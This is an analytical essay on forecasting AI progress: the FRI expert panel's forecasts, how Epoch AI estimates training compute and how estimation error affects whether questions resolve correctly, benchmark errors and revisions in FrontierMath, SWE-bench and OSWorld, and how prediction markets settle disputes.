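LEAP is a larger and longer project, which FRI plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words.

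Forecasters usually give a median for numeric questions, and on many they also give a 25th and a 75th percentile. FRI can then separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Suppose expert $i$ has a forecast distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. If all $N$ distributions are pooled with equal weight, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the pool is

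$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the experts' average uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues estimate that they account for 49% and 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, respectively. A headline that gives only the median expert's view leaves out both. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

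While the panel is running, FRI can reward accuracy only on questions that resolve early, not on forecasts for 2040. It plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on the early questions and see what they believe about other topics, which gives panelists a reputational reason to take near-term questions seriously. Early accuracy may also be a poor guide to the later forecasts, since FRI found no correlation in its earlier tournament between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk.

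The panel decides the answer to some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question on whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Having the panel decide avoids the reliance on one judge in the earlier tournament's question about Nick Bostrom.

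This format has already caused a reporting error. FRI asked panelists how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, offering slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that the question's wording did not justify presenting the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" could enter 25% while giving no chance to a world that most panelists would call rapid. FRI accepted the criticism and revised its report, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

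### What the panel expects

The median expert in LEAP expects AI to have large effects, but expects much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies predict. In 2025, the median expert forecast that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of US working hours. The expert median for the best FrontierMath score by 2030 was 75%, compared with 50% among the public. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers.

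The forecast for working hours has the same weakness as the AI Digest's revenue question. FRI told panelists that AI assisted with about 2% of working hours, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was nine times the figure panelists saw but only about four times the revised one. If panelists reasoned in multiples, the revised figure would have led them to forecast about 37%, but they might have kept the same forecast if they imagined how people would work in 2030.

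The panel also forecast data-centre capacity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83. All three forecasts fall within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

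### Asking the same question twice

A survey's average can change between waves because different people answered. To rule this out, FRI compared the same panelists' answers to an identical question about AI's impact by 2040, which it asked in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

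Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level moved from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" nine months later.

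Repeating the question doesn't by itself show why people changed their answers. They may have responded to news about AI, thought harder about the same facts, or interpreted a vague question differently the second time. The individual changes suggest that some of the movement was noise. FRI reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. If those shares apply to the 264 people, about 40 made large moves up and 29 made large moves down. If large moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

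More survey waves would help separate these causes. Random differences in how people answer should roughly cancel out across waves, while changes made in response to news should follow particular events. If the same people keep raising the same forecast, they were probably reacting too slowly, because someone who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now. Two waves are too few to look for that pattern.

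### The first answers

One of LEAP's benchmark forecasts proved too low almost immediately. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems from international contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark's problems from the third quarter of 2025.

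The benchmark's maintainers keep adding problems, so later models may score lower on newer sets. But FRI says the 2026 answer will be at least 33%, so the median expert's error can only grow.

The size of the error is less certain than its direction. A reader commenting on FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. When FRI asked the question, four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' median forecast of 14% amounted to about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in 20. The question also takes the best result from many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The reader also concluded that progress was smaller than it looked because the earlier models had together solved three different problems, but this does little to excuse the forecasts, which were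 for the best single model.

Luck also complicates a LEAP question about AI's forecasting ability. In February 2026, FRI published the panel's forecasts of when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of those who gave early dates did not think the milestone would mean much. The human score dates from 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing them requires statistical adjustments. There is also a new test every two weeks. If each of 26 independent rounds gave some system a 3% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be 55%.

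AI progress is also close to overtaking the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon. FRI asked about the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panelists may have seen the result before they answered.

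The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months from the 1.5-hour starting point. If the record instead doubled every five months from the Mythos result, it would reach about nine hours by the end of 2026, passing the milestone of a model completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that milestone in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037.

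The experts' two medians are hard to reconcile with each other, regardless of the actual results. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 implies one doubling every two and a half to three years, far slower than the pace they expected for 2026. The medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. Others may have estimated a length and a date separately without checking the growth rate they implied.

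## Questions on training compute

A question about training compute often resolves to an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three or more, whereas a benchmark question usually resolves to a measured score. When organisers score forecasters against a compute estimate, the error in that estimate carries over into the forecasters' scores.

### Operations, dollars and megawatts

Some questions ask for the number of operations (FLOP) in the largest training run, others for its cost, and others for the size of the cluster, the group of connected chips used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the operations needed to train the final version of a system, excluding failed runs and earlier experiments. Some Metaculus questions use the petaFLOPS-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

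Cost is harder to define. Suppose, using invented round prices, that a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and trains a model on them for 100 days. Buying the chips costs $3 billion. If they last four years, the run uses up about $205 million of their value. Renting them for the run at $2 an hour each would cost $480 million. The answer to a question about "the cost" could therefore vary by a factor of about 15 if the question doesn't specify a method. In its projections of future models, Epoch AI measures investment in the largest run by the purchase price of the cluster's hardware, which gives the highest of these figures.

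For power, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{power} = \text{chips} \times \text{watts per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{building overhead}$$

An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this figure by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by another 1.08 for cooling and other uses in the building. On this basis, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 138 megawatts.

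Outsiders can often see a large building and its power supply, but these show how fast a developer could train a model, not how long any run lasted. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and its owner might spend much of that time serving customers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast of data-centre capacity has the same limitation when used as a forecast of training compute.

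### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer reports the total, Epoch uses it. Otherwise Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, a standard language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it,

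$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the parameter count $N$ should include only the active ones.

The shortcut is fairly accurate when the inputs are known. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design underlies today's language models, layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high. Almost all of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which contain many parameters but require almost no arithmetic.

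The other main method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is usually 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch assumed a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 30% utilisation:

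$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25\times10^{14} \times 0.3 = 8.1\times10^{21}$$

With 50% utilisation, the answer would be 1.35 × 10²². The number format can matter more, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch thought the answer could change by a factor of four depending on the precision and which parts of the chip the developers used, neither of which it knew.

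If the inputs for both methods are unavailable, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since that would be circular. Forecasting contests that use the estimates have the same problem, because the answer to a compute question then depends partly on benchmark scores.

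Epoch labels its figures by confidence, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts Epoch's figures, quotes the warning that speculative estimates "may change substantially as more information comes to light".

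### The 2022 forecasts of spending

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would settle the question if no authoritative source existed. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a median forecast of $35 million for 2024 among the 31 or so superforecasters who answered. The median of their 95th-percentile forecasts was $70 million.

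By 2023, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run already exceeded the 2024 median. Only one date has resolved on Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following*, at $178 million, which is five times the superforecasters' median and well outside their range. Metaculus users did much better, though they may have had later information. Their median for that date was $128 million, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million. Their forecasts for the most distant date are less useful because the median and upper quartile are both about $1 billion, the top of the question's range.

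The superforecasters' implied growth rate was less accurate than their 2024 forecast. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow about 9% a year, reaching roughly $300 million in 2050. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI had assumed $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years after that. Hadshar noted in 2023 that Cotra's figure was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate of the most expensive run to date, so it could have turned out too high. A later Metaculus median of $734 million for an upcoming date suggests that Cotra's figure was closer than the superforecasters'.

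Cotra started from how much companies might pay for a transformative system and worked backwards. Many forecasters in the tournament instead multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those who argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that fast growth could not last, and that cheaper chips and a shortage of text would limit spending. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them during the debate, which made their forecasts on this question less accurate.

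*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it was spending on GPT-4 when forecasting ended in October 2022. This could explain the median forecast of $35 million, but not the 8.4-year doubling time. The paper also found that the tournament's 90% range for yearly spending growth did not overlap with the 80% range Epoch had derived from past trends.

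The tournament's answers imply a forecast of training compute, though it did not ask for one directly. At the superforecasters' median price for 2024, 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is 20 times as much. The superforecasters' growth rates for spending and price imply about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2050. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, continuing current trends to 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. Measured from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 30 times the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050. Multiplying medians does not give a forecast that any one person made, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap this large.

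### Forecasts of operations

Metaculus asked forecasters directly about the number of operations used in training. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* has two conflicting answers for January 2022, which the tournament analysis left unsettled, and the accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on which one is used. The crowd's median was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, which is 25% higher than the 13,542 that Prieto used but 19 times lower than the 321,000 that Metaculus later displayed. Swapping Metaculus' answers for 2022 and 2023 would make them consistent, since the record would then rise from 31,700 to 321,000, but it is not certain that they were swapped by mistake.

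For the last date, the end of 2030, the final median was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The middle half of the distribution ran from 6.1 × 10²⁶, barely above the estimate for Grok 4, to 9.5 × 10²⁸. Epoch's projection for 2030 is about five times the top of that range. Epoch's projection assumes that trends continue, while the crowd also had to allow for the chance that money, chips or electricity run short, so the two don't directly conflict.

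Hypermind's two compute questions compared countries and organisations. Steinhardt left them out of his review of the first year, and there seems to be no public account of how accurate the forecasts were. Such comparisons are especially sensitive to estimation error because both sides are uncertain. For example, if one country's largest run is estimated to be twice the size of another's, and each estimate has an independent one-standard-deviation error of a factor of two, the error in the ratio is a factor of 2.7. There is then a 24% chance that the country with the lower estimate actually has the larger run.

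Relying on an official body creates a different risk, that the question is never scored. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The crowd gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs above this size. The 32 forecasters received no score, although most of them were probably right about the compute.

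### Fewer figures, and a smaller flagship

Resolving these questions has become harder because leading developers now treat training compute as a trade secret. No public estimate appears to exist for closed frontier models released in 2026. Our World in Data separates figures reported by developers from Epoch's estimates, and its chart shows no value for a model with neither. The recorded maximum could therefore be lower than the compute used in the largest actual training run.

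The recorded maximum can also be too high. Suppose ten models all used the same compute and each estimate has an independent error of a factor of two. The highest estimate will typically be 2.9 times the true value, because it has the largest upward error. Missing models bias the published record downward, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

Even a perfect record of training compute may be a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier releases in OpenAI's GPT series were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that GPT-5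 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage that improves a pretrained model's reasoning and behaviour.

Someone who extrapolated the compute of the largest training run could still have been right, since Grok 4 set a new record, but they would have been wrong to assume that OpenAI's best model would be the one it trained with the most compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training productively, but nobody can score that prediction without a public estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's 2026 models.

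The change also showed how narrow the definition is. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. It also isn't entirely clear whether the definition includes post-training. Epoch says in its documentation that it records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column, while the description that Our World in Data quotes includes fine-tuning in the total. This made little difference when post-training was a tiny share of the work, but a model with 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10²⁶ of post-training would pass a threshold of 10²⁷ only if post-training counted.

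### A threshold of 10²⁷

A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, shows how organisers try to deal with these problems. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model on at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate answers for American and other developers. In mid-December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd forecast of 81% for an American developer and 55% for a non-American one. (Both can happen, so the two need not add up to 100%.)

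The organisers will use the developer's statement if there is one, and Epoch's estimate otherwise. If Epoch has stopped producing estimates, they will consult experts or other research organisations. The title refers to training, but a model counts only if it is published before the deadline, so the answer could remain No even if a company trained one in early 2027 and kept it private.

The rules do not clearly cover the case that now looks most likely, in which Epoch still publishes estimates but has none for the model in question. The organisers say they will wait for Epoch's figure but do not say for how long. They will also void the question if new information shows that a model from before the question opened had already reached 10²⁷. Grok 4 predates the question, so if Epoch doubled its estimate for that model, the question would be void and everyone who had forecast Yes would lose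 their score instead of winning.

That doubling would not be extraordinary. Estimates of compute err by multiplication, so it makes sense to treat the error as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ and one standard deviation is a factor of two. The threshold is exactly one standard deviation above the estimate:

$$P(C > 10^{27}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(10^{27}/5\times10^{26})}{\ln 2}\right) = 1-\Phi(1) \approx 0.16$$

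Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A factor of two is close to the error Epoch allows for its most reliable category, because a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. The table repeats the calculation for each of Epoch's labels and adds the estimate needed for a 95% probability that a model had passed the threshold.

| Epoch's label | 90% interval | One standard deviation | Chance that 5 × 10²⁶ is really above 10²⁷ | Estimate needed for 95% certainty |
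|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | factor of 2.0 | 15% | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | factor of 4.1 | 31% | 10²⁸ |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | factor of 8.1 | 37% | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative ignores these labels when it resolves the question, so a speculative estimate of 1.01 × 10²⁷ counts as a Yes and a confident estimate of 0.99 × 10²⁷ counts as a No. This keeps the rule simple, but when an estimate is near the threshold, the resolution is only slightly better than a coin toss at showing whether the actual compute exceeded it.

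### What a wrong resolution does to the scores

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will pass 10²⁷ FLOP and another gives 30%. The published estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the organisers resolve the question as No, but the model actually used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the next table averages the two outcomes, weighting Yes by 16% and No by 84%.

| Forecast | Brier score as recorded (No) | Brier score on the truth (Yes) | Weighted average |
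|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The first forecaster should have led by 0.45 but instead trails by 0.55. A wrong resolution always moves the gap between two forecasters by twice the difference between their probabilities, which is 1.00 here. Over 38 questions, the number FRI had scored in its tournament by 2025, this error changes the gap in their average scores by 0.026, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

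Scoring both outcomes and averaging them, as in the last column, reduces the first forecaster's deficit to 0.39 and avoids treating a marginal estimate as certain. This works only if the estimator's error bars are right, and contestants may dislike a score that counts an event as 16% true. Organisers could also ask for the number of operations instead of whether it exceeds a threshold, so that a twofold error in the estimate would change the answer by a factor of two rather than switch it from Yes to No.

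### Forecasting the estimate

When a question resolves by a published estimate, forecasters predict the estimate rather than the true amount of compute, which avoids disputes about the true figure. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022) makes this explicit with the word "estimated". Its last forecasts close in January 2123, so resolving them also depends on someone still compiling estimates in about a century.

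Under such a rule, forecasters have to predict the estimator's behaviour as well as the developers'. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that an American company will publish a model trained on more than 10²⁷ FLOP by the deadline. If one does, she thinks there is a 75% chance that anyone will publish a figure for it, and an 85% chance that the figure will be above the threshold. She also allows a 5% chance of a mistaken Yes if no such model exists. If organisers treat a missing figure as No, her probability that the question resolves Yes is

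$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.52$$

Under a proper scoring rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting 52%, not 80%. If organisers instead annul the question when a large model has no figure, there is an 80% chance that they score it, and she should forecast 0.52 ÷ 0.80, or 65%, even though her belief about the world is the same. A reader who takes her 52% as a forecast of training compute will think she expects much slower growth than she does.

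## Benchmarks that changed before the questions resolved

Resolving a benchmark question usually doesn't require the guesswork of a compute estimate, because someone runs the test and publishes a score. But a question that stays open for years depends on the test staying the same. Maintainers correct faulty problems, replace tasks, change the software around the model and sometimes abandon a test. Any of these changes can alter which forecasts count as correct.

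### Errors in FrontierMath

By mid-2025 FrontierMath had 350 problems, 300 in difficulty Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put known, uncorrected errors at 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. Tier 4 now has 43 problems.

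A fatal error can mean that a correct answer gets no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem that Epoch had misstated. Several models correctly answered the problem as printed, but the answer key was for the problem Epoch had meant to ask.

If a third of FrontierMath's problems contain errors like this, a perfect system would score about 67% on the original version. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected a best score of 75% by 2030, which was very unlikely on that version because a model would have to reproduce some of Epoch's mistakes. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version, so the forecast was years too slow for that version.

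Traders unknowingly had the same problem. Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* lists a market on which people traded $155,000. The benchmark's errors made a Yes practically impossible, however good the models were. The best score that year was 40.7%, so the errors didn't change the answer, but they could have decided a similar question for 2026.

The correction also makes it hard to compare models across versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, which is 18 of the 48 private problems. If all the problems that Epoch later changed were private and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of them, its 18 solutions would be 44% of the 41 private problems that remain. If it could also solve all 12 corrected problems, its score would be 73%. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected version,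 so the rise from 38% could be mostly due to progress or almost entirely due to the correction.

Smaller changes matter when a question has a threshold. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. Respondents to the AI Digest's 2025 survey made their forecasts under the smaller budget, but the 40.7% score that resolved the question probably came from the larger one. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of several models. After the fixes, GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting got both problems right, which raised its score by up to 4 percentage points. A forecasting platform would count those points only if it accepts revisions to the first published figure.

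### Ceilings and leaks in coding tests

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the earlier benchmark's problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that rejected working solutions for lacking a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

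That share is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both forecasts were above the ceiling, so some of their apparent overoptimism about AI may have been misplaced trust in the benchmark.

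The survey's forecast of 88% might even have been too low for a version of the benchmark without the faulty problems. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, or about 404 problems. If none of those were faulty, the record-holder had solved 97% of the 418 sound problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the record-holder had done the same, its score on the sound problems would be 89%.

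However, the models had been trained on some of the answers, because the problems come from public code that developers also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, across 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. In one case, Google's model needed only the task's identification number. Removing the faulty tests would raise the record score and removing the effect of memorization would lower it, but OpenAI did not estimate a score corrected for both.

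Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%. Other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's count is well above that range, and the 87% is weaker evidence that the problems are solvable if models solved some "impossible" ones from memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has a public set of 731 tasks. It then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

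The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks, which models can pass because some of the tests are too lax and accept incomplete work. The score on the sound tasks could then be anywhere from 72% to 100%. A question on whether a model would pass 80% would resolve Yes on the published score, but the score on sound tasks could be above or below 80%.

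### An answer that changed after publication

OSWorld's maintainers revise the benchmark continuously. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and maintainers have since rewritten a tenth of the instructions. A tenth of the tasks also depend on live data from the web. The survey's starting value of 24.5% and its year-end answer therefore came from different sets of tasks. Unless someone kept testing new models on the old tasks, nobody can say how the question would have resolved on the version that existed when respondents made their forecasts.

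The answer then changed from 66.3% to 72.6%. This increased the error in the survey's median forecast and determined which traders were paid. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* offered ten-point ranges and used the AI Digest as its source. On 17 January 2026, it paid people who had chosen 70–80%, a range that traders had priced at 83%. If the answer had stayed at 66.3%, it would have paid those who chose 60–70%, which was priced at 7%. The change would have increased the error of a 68% point forecast from about 2 points to 5, while someone who had put all her money on 60–70% would have lost everything instead of winning.

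Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, faced the same kind of choice in its market on the television audience for the 2025 Oscars. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that the *New York Times* published a figure within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi's rules said that a figure in a major news source would settle the market, so it kept the first, and traders who had predicted the correct number lost. Applied to OSWorld, the same policy would have paid out bets on the 60–70% range if traders had taken 66.3% as the first published answer. Settling on the first figure is quick and spares the winners a later reversal, but it can reward traders for predicting a mistake in the source.

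### Two scores for the same model

A model's score can depend as much on the tester's choices as on the tasks. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI's highest score for it was 18.7%. A question on whether any model would pass 20% by early 2025 would have resolved Yes on OpenAI's figure and, if o3 was the best model, No on Epoch's. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power per problem. Another possible reason it gives is that OpenAI tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

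For the smaller o3-mini the gap was wider, at 32% according to OpenAI and 11% according to Epoch. This gap led to a dispute in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which Manifold resolved as above 30% based on OpenAI's figure. The market's highest range was 30–100%, and traders soon gave it an 89% probability, which left little to forecast. Manifold opened a second market under the same title with finer ranges at the top.

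One trader objected that a company's own score, from a test run under different conditions, could not be compared with Epoch's scores for other models. Another replied that the rules allowed outside tools and better software, so OpenAI's system counted even if the model alone would have scored much lower. The rules did exclude having the grader pick the best of several answers, and spending more on computing than a person would earn for the same work. Traders could not easily check the computing cost. A comment from Epoch's side on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* said that Epoch didn't know why the scores were higher. The trader who defended the resolution admitted that Manifold might have to reverse it if the AI Digest, the official source, refused to count the 32%.

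The dispute did not matter for the first market, because Epoch's own tests produced a score of 40.7% by the end of the year and both readings gave the same range. In the second market, the lowest range was 0–35%, which contained both 11% and 32%. At one point Manifold traders gave that range a 57% chance and gave 40–45%, the range containing the final answer, only a 9% chance. This progress would have come too late to make the dispute about testers irrelevant for a question that closed in the spring.

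In another market about the leading model on FrontierMath, the author still hadn't decided by November 2025 whether to use Epoch's score or the highest reported one. According to Manifold, the author's solution was to have an uninvolved person guess which model was truly best if the scores were not comparable. This removes the conflict of interest, but traders then have to forecast a stranger's opinion.

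### Who decides

Kalshi leaves disputes to a member of staff. Polymarket, another large prediction market, lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on them, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote. The obvious guess is normally the true answer, so the system mostly works.

Settling a question by vote failed on Polymarket in March 2025, when the question was whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group who had bet on Yes waited until Polymarket's staff were away and then demanded a vote, arguing that an abandoned agreement from February counted. A staff member objected with two minutes left, too late for people to change their votes. Polymarket saw which way the vote was going and reversed its own recommendation, and 99% of the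 vote went to Yes. Benchmark questions seem just as vulnerable, since few voters would know whether a test result came from the right harness.

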